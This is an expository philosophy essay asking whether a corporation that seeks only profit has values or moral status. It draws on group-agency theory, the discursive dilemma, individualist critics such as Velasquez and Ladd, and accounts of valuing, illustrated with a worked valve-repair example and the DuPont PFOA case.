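# Whether a Corporation That Seeks Only Profit Has Values, and the Moral Status of Profit-Seeking Agents

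## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A business corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a single body. It can own property, hire people, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it continues to exist when its managers and shareholders change. Most business corporations exist to make a profit. Since at least the late 1970s, philosophers and business ethicists have argued about whether a corporation can have moral duties of its own, beyond those of the people who work in it. They have reached no consensus, as Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues report in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*.

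The argument is sharpest for a corporation that seeks only profit. Does it have values? Is it a moral agent, a moral patient or both? A moral agent has moral duties, and people can fairly blame or praise it. A moral patient is something that people can wrong, and its interests count for their own sake. Something has moral status if it is either or both of these.

### Why one answer does not settle the others

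For an ordinary adult human, the answer to all three questions is yes, which is probably why people run them together. For others, the answers can differ. A newborn baby is a moral patient, since anyone who hurts it for no reason wrongs it, but nobody thinks the baby has duties. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) gives babies and some animals as familiar examples of moral patients without duties, and suggests that corporations may be the reverse. A well-organised company might be able to judge what is right and act on that judgement, and so deserve blame when it does wrong, yet matter only for what it does for others.

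Jon Garthoff, whose argument Mansell and colleagues summarise, draws the same distinction on slightly different grounds. In his view, a being has moral standing if it is conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, and it has obligations if it can think about reasons and regulate its conduct by them. He concludes that a corporation has obligations because it has procedures for deliberating and acting, but lacks moral standing because it is not conscious. Vaidya, in *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (2025), argues that corporations do have moral standing, because intelligence tied to preferences is enough for it, with or without feeling.

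Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, distinguish a duty that concerns a thing from a duty owed to it. If you promise a friend to look after her hat, your duty concerns the hat, but you owe that duty to your friend. Only a moral patient can be owed a duty, as your friend is here.

Lovett and Riedener conclude that organisations themselves can claim nothing, though some of their test cases seem to suggest otherwise. They imagine Goldman Sachs writing to an electoral commissioner to demand the vote, and a lawyer for Standard Oil pleading, in the style of 1911, that breaking up the company would violate its right to life. Both requests seem absurd. But someone who signs a contract with the University of Oxford and then goes on holiday instead seems to have wronged the university, and someone who grew up happily in an orphanage seems to owe it some gratitude, even after all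 the staff have changed. Lovett and Riedener think people should treat organisations as if they had such claims, out of respect for the members' interests.

Having values is also different from being open to blame. A toddler who adores her brother plainly treats something as worth having, but she is too young for anyone to blame her as they would an adult. Nor do values have to be good. A swindler who thinks money is worth any amount of other people's misery has terrible values. People who complain that a company "has no values" often mean that it has values like the swindler's. The more basic question here is whether the company values anything at all, good or bad.

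Whether a corporation is a moral agent does not settle whether it has values either. List defines a moral agent as one that can make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them properly. A person can have that capacity and seldom use it, so you can know that someone has it and still know little about what they care about.

Corporations are legal persons, but that doesn't settle whether they are moral persons. Legal personhood, as List explains it, is a package of legal powers, permissions and responsibilities, which a legislature can grant for purely practical reasons. For example, the law lets a university own buildings and employ staff because it needs to do both to carry out its work. Moral personhood also brings duties and powers, but whoever has it matters intrinsically, and no legislature can grant that or take it away. The distinction has practical consequences. In *Citizens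 United* (2010), the US Supreme Court gave corporations broad rights to spend money on political speech. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Corporations, Animals, and Legal Personhood* attacks the decision on the ground that corporations lack moral standing, so that whatever rights they have come from the law alone. It also insists that people must be able to sue corporations, which is consistent with denying them moral standing.

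### Goals, values and agents

A moral agent must first be an agent, and the usual account of agency includes no moral conditions. According to List, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that specify how it would like things to be (its desires or goals), and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with its beliefs. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is tea in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. This account is functional, meaning that it identifies these states by what they do, regardless of what they consist of or whether any feeling accompanies them.

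Philip Pettit, who developed the theory of group agency with List, illustrates it with a small robot that keeps cylinders upright on a tabletop. When its sensors detect that a cylinder has fallen, the robot rolls to it, grips it and stands it up. If the next one falls at the far edge or is fatter, the robot takes another route or widens its grip to get the same result. That flexibility is the reason for crediting it with a goal, which is a state that a system reliably acts to bring about. A toy with a weighted base also comes upright after a knock, but nothing in it detects that it has tipped over and selects a remedy.

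So the robot has a goal, and on the functional account it is a very simple agent. Most people would say it doesn't value upright cylinders. Valuing something means treating it as worth pursuing or respecting, not merely pursuing it, though philosophers disagree about what that extra element is.

Like the robot, a firm can meet the three conditions. It forms beliefs from sales figures and engineers' reports, gets its goal from its decision rule, and acts on both through managers' instructions to staff. A group agent is an organised group that uses a decision procedure to form and act on its own beliefs and goals. Many groups are not group agents. List gives the example of the pedestrians on a street at a given moment, whose behaviour is no easier to explain if an observer treats them as one agent.

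A system can also pursue one end for the sake of another. The robot rolls toward a cylinder in order to lift it, and lifts it in order to have it upright. Rolling and lifting are instrumental ends because the robot pursues them to serve another end. Having the cylinders upright is its final end, or terminal objective, which it pursues for its own sake. In a firm, market share and a good safety record might both be instrumental ends. Calling an end "final" means only that it serves no further end, not that it is worth anything or that the system takes it to be.

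### The profit-only rule

A profit-only firm is a firm whose decision rule ranks options by expected profit and by nothing else. Written out, the rule is to choose the option *a* that maximises

E [ Σₜ ( Rₜ(*a*) − Cₜ(*a*) ) / (1 + r)ᵗ ]

Here Rₜ(*a*) is the firm's revenue in year *t* if it takes option *a*, and Cₜ(*a*) is what it pays out in that year. The yearly discount rate is r, and dividing by (1 + r)ᵗ discounts later sums, because money that arrives in ten years is worth less to the firm than money it has now. Σ adds up the discounted amounts for all the years. E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

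Harm to other people has no term of its own in this formula. It can enter only through R and C, as a fine, a lawsuit, a boycott, or higher wages for staff who dislike the work. A legal prohibition enters the same way, as the penalty times the chance of having to pay it. This doesn't make the firm malicious, and the rule will often favour decent conduct, because decent conduct is often profitable. But because nothing except profit counts, the rule ranks two options equally if they would bring exactly the same profit, even when one of them poisons a river.

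The profit-only firm is an idealisation, like a frictionless surface in physics. People dispute whether real firms fit it and whether the law requires them to try.

### The valve

Suppose a profit-only firm runs a plant with a worn valve. Repairing it would cost 10 million. Without the repair, there is a 10% chance of a spill that would do 200 million of harm to people living nearby. The courts would make the firm pay 60 million of that. All sums are in today's money.

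| Option | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost, counting all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the valve | 10 million | 10 million |
| Leave it alone | 10% of 60 million = 6 million | 10% of 200 million = 20 million |

The firm compares 10 with 6 and does not repair. Anyone who counted all the harm would compare 10 with 20 and repair. (The 60 million does not come on top of the 200 million, since it is compensation that passes from the firm to its neighbours.)

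The firm will repair the valve if the liability rises above 100 million, because 10% of the liability then exceeds 10 million. It would leave the valve alone at 99 million and repair it at 101 million, although the danger to the neighbours is the same in both cases. It would also repair the valve if the liability stayed at 60 million but the chance of a spill rose above one in six.

DuPont seems to have faced a similar choice. For six decades it released a chemical called PFOA while making Teflon. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstruct a 1984 meeting from internal documents disclosed in litigation. DuPont's executives already knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood, and they had just learned that it was in the water supplies of nearby communities. They could stop using it, keep using it but invest in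 reducing emissions, or continue as before. They chose the last option, and the company doubled production.

Polluting made financial sense in that calculation in large part because the penalties came so late. DuPont began to pay serious sanctions only 33 years later, and Shapira and Zingales put the 1984 value of a $1 billion sanction in 2017 at $100 million, which implies a discount rate of about 7% a year. On their figures, polluting without abatement was worthwhile as long as the executives put the chance of detection and punishment below 19%. If the firm with the valve also had 33 years before its 60 million fell due, the expected cost of leaving the valve alone would drop from 6 million to about 0.6 million at the same discount rate.

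The case is good evidence that a large, respected company can face the valve problem in real life, and that the profitable choice can be the harmful one. It is weaker evidence that DuPont sought only profit, because people who weigh other things, but weigh them badly, can also make the choice that maximises profit. Shapira and Zingales can rule out simple ignorance of the legal risk, because insiders were calling PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". They cannot confirm what probability the executives had in mind, though they find it hard to imagine that it was above 19%.

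The imaginary firm is free of that uncertainty because its rule is known exactly. It does not seem to value the river or the neighbours, since it protects them when the liability is 101 million but stops when the liability falls to 99 million. If it values anything, the obvious candidate is profit, which it pursues reliably, flexibly and for its own sake. But the robot pursues upright cylinders in the same way.

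There are four main views. Individualists hold that only individual people act, value and bear moral responsibility, so any values behind the unrepaired valve belong to managers, directors or shareholders. Christopher McMahon's *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations* (1995) defends the moral part of this view, that only individual humans can have rights and duties. The second view is that the firm has a goal but no values, and that moral criticism of it is a category mistake. A sceptical reader sets out this position in a question to the website AskPhilosophers. The third view, held by List and others, is that a firm can be a moral agent in its own right if its organisation lets it make moral judgements and act on them, in which case it may be to blame for the valve. The fourth view treats profit as a means to other ends, such as what the owners care about. Hart and Zingales's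 *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) presents an economic version, arguing that companies should follow their investors' preferences, which may include a preference for clean rivers.

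## The view that only the people in a firm have values

The individualist view has a long history. In the 1240s Pope Innocent IV forbade church judges to excommunicate a corporate body, such as a college or a cathedral chapter, because the sentence might punish innocent members. He treated such a body as a person only by a legal fiction. About ten years later, Thomas Aquinas defended the ban because people are excommunicated for mortal sin, sin consists in acts, and acts generally belong to individuals. He made an exception for things that many people do together, such as hauling a boat too heavy for one person, but he doubted that a whole community would ever consent to evil unanimously.

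Modern individualists still make both arguments, that only people act and that punishing a corporation as a whole also punishes members who did nothing. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) separate the two, distinguishing metaphysical arguments about what kind of thing a corporation is from moral arguments about whether people should hold it responsible.

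### "The firm values profit" as shorthand

In the 1970s the British philosopher Anthony Quinton applied the same thinking to attitudes. He took talk of groups believing, wanting and deciding to be an indirect way of talking about their members. On his view, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most industrial workers are. By the same reasoning, a firm values profit if all or most of its people do.

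A profit-only firm's decision rule ranks options only by profit, but perhaps nobody connected with the firm wants that profit for its own sake. A fitter may want his wages, the plant manager her bonus, and the shareholders a comfortable retirement.

In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction that links contracts among workers, suppliers, lenders and owners. They pointed out that nobody attributes intentions to the wheat market, and they thought it was just as mistaken to attribute them to a firm. In their view, a firm's behavior is the outcome of many people pursuing their own ends under the terms they have agreed to.

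An individualist can treat "the firm values profit" as shorthand for a longer account in which all the values belong to people. The owners appointed directors to look after their money, the directors adopted a rule and tied the managers' pay to it, and the managers apply it.

It also contains a rule, and people who work under a rule may act on priorities they don't hold elsewhere. Moore (2016), in *Corporate agency, character, purpose and the common good*, quotes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that a corporate executive must ignore some considerations he might feel obliged to recognise as a parent, consumer or citizen. The manager who turns down the repair may spend her weekend clearing rubbish from the same river. An individualist will say that the priorities she acts on at work are still hers, since she has put her job ahead of the river.

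### Who originates an act

The best-known modern argument for individualism about responsibility comes from Velasquez (1983), in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*. It runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility for an act belongs to the agent or agents in whom the act originates.
2. An act originates in an agent who forms the intention to bring it about, possibly with other people's help, and who carries out that intention through bodily movements under the agent's own direct control.
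3. A corporation, considered apart from its members, has no mind to form intentions and no body that it directly controls.
4. So corporate acts originate in the people who form the plans and make the movements, and those people are responsible for them.

"Direct control" here means the kind of control you have over your own arm. A director who dictates a letter refusing the repair meets both conditions, because she forms the intention and moves her own lips. The firm has no body, so every movement made in its name is some person's movement.

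Velasquez's short statement of the argument sets aside negligence and omissions, so it doesn't directly cover the failure to repair the valve, which is an omission. Usually someone has also performed a related act, such as signing a budget that leaves out the repair. But if each department assumed that another would deal with the valve, nobody meets the two conditions. The individualist then needs a further principle about who ought to have acted.

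Anyone who accepts the functional account of agency will dispute step 2. If anything that functions as an intention is an intention, then perhaps employees' movements can play the same role for a firm as an arm's movements play for a person. The obvious reply is that a fitter, unlike an arm, has a mind of his own and can refuse. Velasquez stresses that the people who carry out corporate acts are autonomous.

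Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argues that a central argument for a separate corporate agent rests on the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part. He illustrates the mistake with Aquinas's example of people hauling a boat. None of them moved the boat alone, but it doesn't follow that some further being moved it, because they moved it together. Velasquez concludes that members are always causally responsible for what a corporation does, and that its intentions are only "as if" intentions. People can predict the valve firm's decisions by treating it as if it wanted money, just as they might treat a chess program as if it wanted to win.

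He also had a practical worry that if a corporation can be the guilty party, the people who did wrong can escape blame. The paper illustrates this with a case drawn from press reports. In 1984 the chip maker National Semiconductor pleaded guilty over faked tests on components for the US military. It accepted responsibility as a company but would not name the employees involved.

David Rönnegard makes a simpler case against corporate moral agency. He argues that a moral agent must be autonomous, meaning that it chooses its own intentions, and that a corporation gets its intentions from people. In *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility* (2024), he calls corporate moral agency a fallacy and argues that the study of corporate conduct should move towards political philosophy and the rule of law. On this approach, it is more useful to ask whether the law should raise the valve firm's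 liability from 60 million to above 100 million, and there is little point in telling the firm that it ought to care about its neighbours.

Moore once defended corporate moral agency and now rejects it. He adopts Velasquez's distinction between moral, causal and compensatory responsibility. He writes that a corporation can cause harm without being morally responsible for it, just as the wind can bring a tree down on a house. Unlike the wind, a corporation can also compensate people for the harm it causes.

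But Moore still thinks that a corporation can have a character, made up of virtues and vices. He used to treat this as a metaphor, but gave that up because metaphors can't cause anything, whereas virtues are supposed to be habits that produce good conduct. A firm's features can also affect how its members act. For example, if every meeting at the valve firm starts with the quarterly figures, engineers may learn to stop mentioning the valve. Moore's position suggests that someone can think only individuals are responsible for what a firm does and still think that some of what people call a firm's values belong to the firm itself.

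### Three directors and a valve

The main reply to individualism comes from the theory of voting. Suppose a board of three directors must decide about the valve. They have agreed to repair it if, and only if, a leak is likely, a repair would stop it and the firm can afford the work. They vote as follows:

| | Is a leak likely? | Would a repair stop it? | Is it affordable? | Repair the valve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
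| Director A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

Although each director is consistent, a board that goes by the majority in every column is not, because it accepts all three reasons for the repair but unanimously rejects the repair itself.

This is the discursive dilemma. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described it for courts, where three judges may find by majority that there was a contract, that the defendant's conduct breached it, and that he is not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give an example with the same pattern as the valve case: three workers vote on giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They add that the problem can build up over time. A board might decide in January that a leak is likely, in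 June that a repair would stop it and in September that the firm can afford it, and then find itself committed to a repair no director supports.

List and Pettit prove that majority voting is not the only procedure with this trouble. They want the group's judgements to be complete (for every claim on the agenda, the group accepts either the claim or its negation), consistent and deductively closed (the group accepts every claim on the agenda that follows from what it has accepted). They then set three conditions on the procedure:

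- **Universal domain:** it works whatever the members think, provided each member's own judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity:** it gives the same result if the members swap views, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a claim depends only on what the members think of that claim, and it depends on this in the same way for every claim.

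No procedure can satisfy all of these requirements in a group of two or more people if the agenda includes two independent claims, along with the claim that both are true and the claim that they are not both true.

The proof for three directors is short. Suppose one director thinks that a leak is likely and that a repair would stop it, another accepts only that a leak is likely, and the third accepts only that a repair would stop it. Then "a leak is likely", "a repair would stop it" and "these are not both true" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters counts, so the board must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness forces it to accept that the first two are both true, although it has rejected each of them.

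Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, prove a version with different conditions. They replace systematicity with independence, under which the group's judgement on each claim still depends only on the members' judgements on that claim, but the rule may vary from claim to claim. They also require the group to accept any claim that every member accepts. If the claims on the agenda are closely enough connected, only dictatorships meet these conditions and give complete and consistent judgements for every combination of members' views. In a dictatorship, the group's judgements always match those of one particular member. Arrow's theorem, which concerns combining people's rankings of three or more options, follows as a special case.

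Whether the theorem applies depends on how closely the claims are connected. Dietrich and List (2012) report in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* that theorists know for which agendas these conditions can hold together. The valve agenda is one of them. Suppose the board accepted a claim, or the repair itself, only if all three directors did, and otherwise treated it as false. The board would never contradict itself and would have no dictator, though it would approve few repairs. If the directors had to rank repairing the valve, replacing it and leaving it alone, the theorem would apply.

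In practice, boards avoid the problem by giving something up. If the directors decide by voting on the three reasons, the board repairs the valve even though every director opposes the repair. If they vote only on the repair, the board leaves the valve alone. List and Pettit also consider requiring a large majority for every judgement. With four claims on the agenda, that majority must exceed three quarters, which on a board of three means everyone. The directors would then agree not to repair the valve, but the board would have no view on whether it was likely to leak.

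### A separate agent, or only a procedure?

The dilemma refutes Quinton's claim as he stated it. A board that votes on each reason and derives its judgement from the results can conclude that the firm should repair the valve even when no director thinks it should. Because a different procedure would produce a different judgement from the same votes, nobody can work out the board's view from the directors' views alone. List and Pettit consider this an important reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right.

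But an individualist doesn't have to defend Quinton. The directors chose the procedure, voted and agreed to accept the result, and someone then telephoned to order the repair. All of this is consistent with Velasquez's argument. It means only that a full account of what the people did must mention the procedure they used, and the individualist's longer story already included a rule.

The article *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* compares a procedure that derives a group's decisions from its members' reasons to a computer program. The members build logical consistency into the procedure, which then derives conclusions from whatever premises they supply. They could build in moral rules in the same way, by banning certain means or ends. But a robot programmed with moral rules would not be regulating its own conduct, and the article concludes that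 a group with such rules would be no more of a moral agent than the robot.

*The collective fallacy* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion without denying that groups act. It argues that a group may lack the full moral agency of its members even if some actions belong irreducibly to the group. That seems right. The valve vote shows that a board can reach a judgement of its own, but judging a leak is very different from understanding why it would be wrong to poison the neighbours.

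Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, objects that the dilemma leaves out how people behave on committees. Director A opposes the repair. If she knows that the votes on the three reasons will decide the matter, she can vote that a leak is unlikely, although she believes the opposite. The claim that a leak is likely then fails by two votes to one, and the firm does not repair the valve. Director C has the same incentive. If both of them do this, the board will find unanimously that a leak is unlikely, although two of the three directors think it likely. Moen concludes that the members control the group's judgements and are therefore responsible for what the group does.

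Moen's objection works best for a small board whose members can guess how the others will vote and care mainly about the outcome. It works less well if the directors would rather be honest, or if the engineers who estimate the risk never learn what the finance department will do with their figure, as is the case for many decisions in large firms. Still, Moen has identified a real weakness in the reply to individualism, because the board's judgement differs from its members' judgements only if enough of them vote sincerely.

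The case of a single owner also helps the individualist. List and Pettit note that a group can escape their theorem by giving up anonymity and letting one person's judgements count as the group's. If one woman owns and runs the valve firm, its judgement about the leak is hers, so no discursive dilemma arises to show that the firm has a mind of its own. But she could follow the same profit-only rule as the board of three and reach the same decision about the valve. It would be odd if the firm began to value profit when she took on two partners. So if a profit-only firm has values of its own, the discursive dilemma can't be the general explanation.

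The valve vote is also about facts, so all three directors could want the same thing and disagree only about leaks and budgets. Boards also vote on moral claims, and the same arithmetic could commit a board to a moral judgement that none of its members holds. Whether the board would then value anything depends on what valuing requires beyond being committed to a judgement, which the theorems do not address.

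### Wrongs that nobody is fully to blame for

Pettit has another argument, about blame. Suppose the board instead has a policy of repairing the valve if it endangers staff, endangers the neighbours or breaks a regulation. Each of the three directors believes a different one of these claims, so all three want the repair. But each claim loses by two votes to one, and if the board goes by those votes, it leaves the valve alone. When the valve bursts, the neighbours cannot point to any director who thought the firm should leave it unrepaired.

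Cases like this create a responsibility gap, a wrong for which no individual can fairly bear the full blame. In 2007 Pettit argued that corporations can meet his three conditions for being responsible, and that people should therefore hold them responsible. Otherwise some of the blame for what a group does may fall on no one, and people would have an incentive to organise themselves to avoid that blame. The comparison with the wind fails here, because nobody can arrange for the wind to do wrong on their behalf.

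The legal scholar John Hasnas replies to Pettit in *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that corporations can be morally responsible, but argues that nobody should hold them responsible. In his view, doing so achieves nothing worthwhile that people could not achieve by other means, and it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. He is partly concerned about collective punishment, as Innocent IV was. Velasquez also argues that nobody can punish a corporation without punishing its members, some of whom may be innocent. If a court fines the valve firm, the money may come from a shareholder who bought in last week, or from a fitter who had asked to do the repair and then lost his job.

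In a passage that Moore quotes, Hasnas describes the language of corporate blame as an efficient way to mobilise public feeling, since "the company poisoned the river" is much easier to say than a list of who approved which budget. That is a reason to talk as if the firm were guilty, but people can do so without believing that it is.

Another way to address the gap is to look for more individual responsibility. Salviato (2024), in *Who is responsible for corporate wrongdoing?*, accepts that individual blame seems to fall short in three kinds of case: when many people each contribute a little without intending the result, when company policy pushes someone into wrongdoing, and when the cause is a bad corporate culture. He expects this more in large companies than in family firms, where it is easier to trace who did what. But because he thinks a corporation lacks the autonomy that blame requires,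 he gives individuals a second, structural responsibility for designing and maintaining the arrangements that led to the harm. The three directors may not be to blame for wanting the wrong thing, but they kept a procedure that could overrule all of them on a matter of safety, and they could have set its result aside.

This closes much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The people who designed a procedure may have died long before it did any damage, and keeping a flawed procedure is usually a smaller wrong than knowingly poisoning a river. An individualist may have to accept that some corporate harms carry less blame than their size suggests.

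Hasnas's remaining claim is that blaming the corporation itself would achieve nothing extra. Salviato gives some reasons to doubt that the law is enough on its own: fines often fail to deter, countries prohibit different things, and legislators are slow to deal with new dangers. But the profit-only firm makes Hasnas's case look stronger. Its rule gives no weight to guilt, so blame can affect its decision about the valve only by costing it money, and a tax of the same size would have the same effect.

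## The view that a profit-only firm has a goal but no values

If blame can affect a firm only as a tax does, blame may be the wrong response. Defenders of the second view accept that a profit-only firm is an agent with its own beliefs and goal, but they think it is an amoral agent, like a cat. A cat stalking a bird has an aim and changes its approach when the bird moves, yet hardly anyone would call it wicked. *Zombies Incorporated*, which takes the example from the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson, uses cats to show that something can have some of an agent's abilities without being a moral agent.

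Philosophers who think that firms can be moral agents also accept that amoral group agents are possible. *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity* (de Haan, 2022) reports that List and Pettit allow for a group whose procedures might restrict its agenda to purely descriptive claims. The directors of such a firm could vote on whether a valve will leak and what a leak would cost, but not on whether a leak would be wrong. List and Pettit expect few groups to restrict themselves like this. A profit-only firm doesn't need the restriction to be amoral, because its directors could vote unanimously that a leak would be wrong and the ranking of its options would stay the same.

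### Morality as an operating condition

The philosopher John Ladd gave the best-known statement of this view in *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations* (1970). By a formal organisation he meant a body with set goals and a hierarchy of offices, so his argument covers universities, trade unions and governments as well as companies. *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility* (Axeman, 1990) reconstructs Ladd's argument in detail.

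Ladd holds that an organisation's decision is rational if it effectively serves the organisation's goals, given the facts. The relevant facts, which Ladd calls "limiting operating conditions", are those that limit what the organisation can do, such as shortages of materials or trained staff, the law, the attitude of the local community and the morale of employees. A moral principle is neither a goal of the organisation nor a fact of this kind, so it has no place in the organisation's reasoning.

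However, facts about people who hold moral principles can count in the firm's decisions. Suppose an engineer at the valve firm tells a meeting that a spill would make children ill. On Ladd's account, their illness matters to the decision only through its cost to the firm, just as harm enters the profit-only formula only through R and C. To make people's rights and interests relevant, someone has to "convert them into pressures of one sort or another", for example through the law or public opinion.

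Ladd borrowed Wittgenstein's term "language-game", a practice whose shared rules determine what people can do with words. In chess, for example, compassion for a piece isn't a reason for or against a move. Ladd thought that words like "honest" and "considerate" have no use in the language-game of organisations, so he considered it a logical mistake to expect an organisation to be honest.

Axeman offers General Motors as a real example. Its 1988 annual report consists almost entirely of goals and financial statements, and gives the overriding goal as "to compete profitably and maintain its world leadership position". This is weak evidence that the company was amoral, because companies write annual reports for shareholders, who mostly want to read about money. World leadership is also not the same as profit, so the report doesn't show that General Motors had only one goal.

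In 1977 the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster objected that Ladd's idea of organisational rationality was too narrow, because an organisation can have moral goals alongside economic ones. That seems right about organisations in general, but it doesn't apply to the profit-only firm, whose rule excludes moral goals by definition. Ladd was describing an ideal of rationality, which he did not admire. He thought parts of it were incompatible with ordinary morality, and that this conflict was one source of alienation in industrial society.

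Ladd also concluded that organisations have no moral rights, because they are not moral persons and have no moral responsibilities. He thought people need have no scruples about coercing an organisation, though they must still respect the individuals who work for it. On this view, the neighbours would not wrong the valve firm by campaigning for a law that would bankrupt it, though they might wrong a fitter who lost his pension. Ladd may be right that firms have no moral rights, but their lack of responsibilities can't be the reason, since babies have moral rights without having responsibilities.

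Ladd's argument also falls short of showing that moral criticism of a firm is a category mistake, because it concerns what can count as a reason inside the organisation. A chess player who ignores a fire alarm to finish a game may be playing perfectly, but a spectator can still tell him that he ought to stop. Similarly, the neighbours can say that the firm acted badly, even if nobody could have used that as a reason in the boardroom. To show that they are making a category mistake, Ladd needs to show that a firm is not the kind of thing that moral criticism can apply to.

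### Danley's machine

John Danley made an argument of that kind in 1980, in reply to the philosopher Peter French. French had argued the year before that corporations are moral persons because their decision-making structures give them intentions. Danley thought that only beings with certain physical and mental properties can be morally responsible. His paper's subtitle was "The Case for Anthropological Bigotry", according to the course slides *Corporate Moral Agency*.

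Danley compared corporations to machines. He argued that if a complicated machine got out of control and wrecked a town, people should be angry with those who designed and operated it, and that it would be perverse to be morally indignant with the machine.

He also discussed chess-playing computers. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* explains that it makes sense to say a computer intends to answer a king's pawn opening with a particular move, but it doesn't follow that the computer is a moral person. The article adds an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A small fire under an apple tree in late autumn can "trick" the tree into blossoming as if it were spring, and people can predict this by treating the tree as if it believed spring had come. French needed the premise that anything with intentions is a moral agent, but if things like chess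 computers and trees count as having intentions, that premise is false.

The comparison with a chess computer works much better for a profit-only firm than for corporations in general. A firm is full of people who understand what a spill would do, whereas no part of a chess computer understands what it is to lose. But a profit-only firm's rule gives no weight to what those people understand.

Danley went further than the second view requires. According to the slides, he denied that corporations can intend anything and held the individuals in them ultimately responsible. But someone who thinks firms have intentions can still use his comparison.

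### What valuing might add to pursuing

If the valve firm pursues profit only in the way the robot pursues upright cylinders, then valuing profit must involve something the firm doesn't do. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what that is, mostly with individual people in mind.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people not only have desires but also want particular desires to move them to act. He called these wants second-order volitions, and he called a creature with desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. He imagined two drug addicts, one who hates his addiction and fights it, and one who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The second addict is a wanton. Frankfurt allowed that a wanton can reason very well about how to get what he wants.

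The valve firm looks like a clever wanton, because its rule ranks ways of making money but doesn't address whether money should be what moves the firm. The directors could add "change the decision rule" to the list of options, and the firm would then have a ranking of its own rule, but they would have to rank that option by expected profit too. If a consultant showed that companies with a binding promise never to poison a river earn more, the profit-only rule would require the directors to replace it. They would be changing the rule for the sake of profit, which doesn't amount to taking a stand on whether profit is worth having.

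Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and that it is unclear why it should represent the agent better than the others do. In *Free Agency* (1975), he distinguished what moves an agent from what the agent judges worthwhile. In one example, a squash player who is losing humiliatingly wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. The player sees no value in doing so, not even a slight value outweighed by the risk. For Watson, a person's values are the considerations that lead to their judgements about what is best to do, all things considered.

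On one reading, the valve firm passes this test. Its ranking is its judgement of what is best and also what moves it to act, so its values and motives always agree. But Watson thinks people are free when they can act on their values, so this reading would make the firm a model of a free agent. It's hard to believe that an agent could be free because it can't question what moves it.

The firm probably fails Watson's test, because to pass it would need some way to ask whether profit is worth pursuing, and its rule provides none. The firm's conduct can depart from its ranking, for example if the plant manager quietly repairs the valve because she is fond of the river. But this doesn't show that the firm judges profit to be worthwhile, just as a room being colder than its thermostat setting doesn't show that the thermostat judges 20 degrees to be worthwhile.

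The valve firm has a stronger claim to having values on Michael Bratman's account. In essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), Bratman treats an important kind of valuing as a policy of giving weight to a consideration when deciding what to do. Someone who values honesty has a standing commitment to treat the fact that an option involves lying as a reason against it, and she keeps to that commitment over time and plans around it. Because this account describes a policy's role in decisions, it is easy to extend to organisations, as Frank Hindriks has done. The valve firm could have a written policy that gives all the weight to profit.

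For Bratman, a policy is a kind of intention, which an agent can settle on and later reconsider. The profit-only rule looks like a policy if the directors adopted it after discussing alternatives and can reconsider it next year. It looks more like the robot's program if the founder fixed it in the charter and left no way to amend it. Two firms could differ in this way even if they made the same decision about every valve.

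But a firm passes Bratman's test more easily when it seeks profit less strictly, because it needs some grounds for reconsidering its rule. If profit is the only permitted ground, the firm is back in the position of the wanton. If the directors may also consider whether the rule is fair to the neighbours, they are making at least one decision on grounds other than profit, so the firm is no longer strictly profit-only.

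Samuel Scheffler's account is the most demanding. In his essay *Valuing* (2010), he argues that valuing something normally involves believing that it is good, being ready to treat considerations about it as reasons for action, being emotionally vulnerable where it is concerned, and regarding those emotions as appropriate. For example, a woman who values a friendship can be hurt if her friend betrays her, and she thinks the hurt would be justified. Scheffler distinguishes this from merely believing that something is valuable, as when someone thinks stamp collecting is worthwhile but has no interest in doing it.

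The valve firm is ready to treat "this would be profitable" as a reason. But when it has a bad quarter, it cuts costs without being upset, even if everyone who works there is upset. *Zombies Incorporated* reports that some philosophers think organisations can have functional equivalents of anger or regret, but a profit-only rule doesn't require them. It's also doubtful that the firm believes profit is good, rather than just having a rule to maximise it.

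Scheffler's emotional condition may seem too strict. A man who is numb with depression but still gets up every morning to feed his daughter surely values her. Scheffler could reply that the man is still emotionally vulnerable, but his illness is masking it. He couldn't say the same of a firm that could never feel anything.

None of these tests depends much on the goal being profit. A charity could rank options only by the number of lives saved and have no way to question that rule. It would be as much a wanton as the valve firm, fail Watson's test for the same reason, and have no more feelings. So if the way the valve firm holds its goal means that it has no values, the charity has none either. Ladd could accept this, since he never limited his argument to businesses. But people who say that profit-seeking companies have no values, yet admire single-minded charities, are probably objecting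 to the goal itself.

### "If you want profit, do this"

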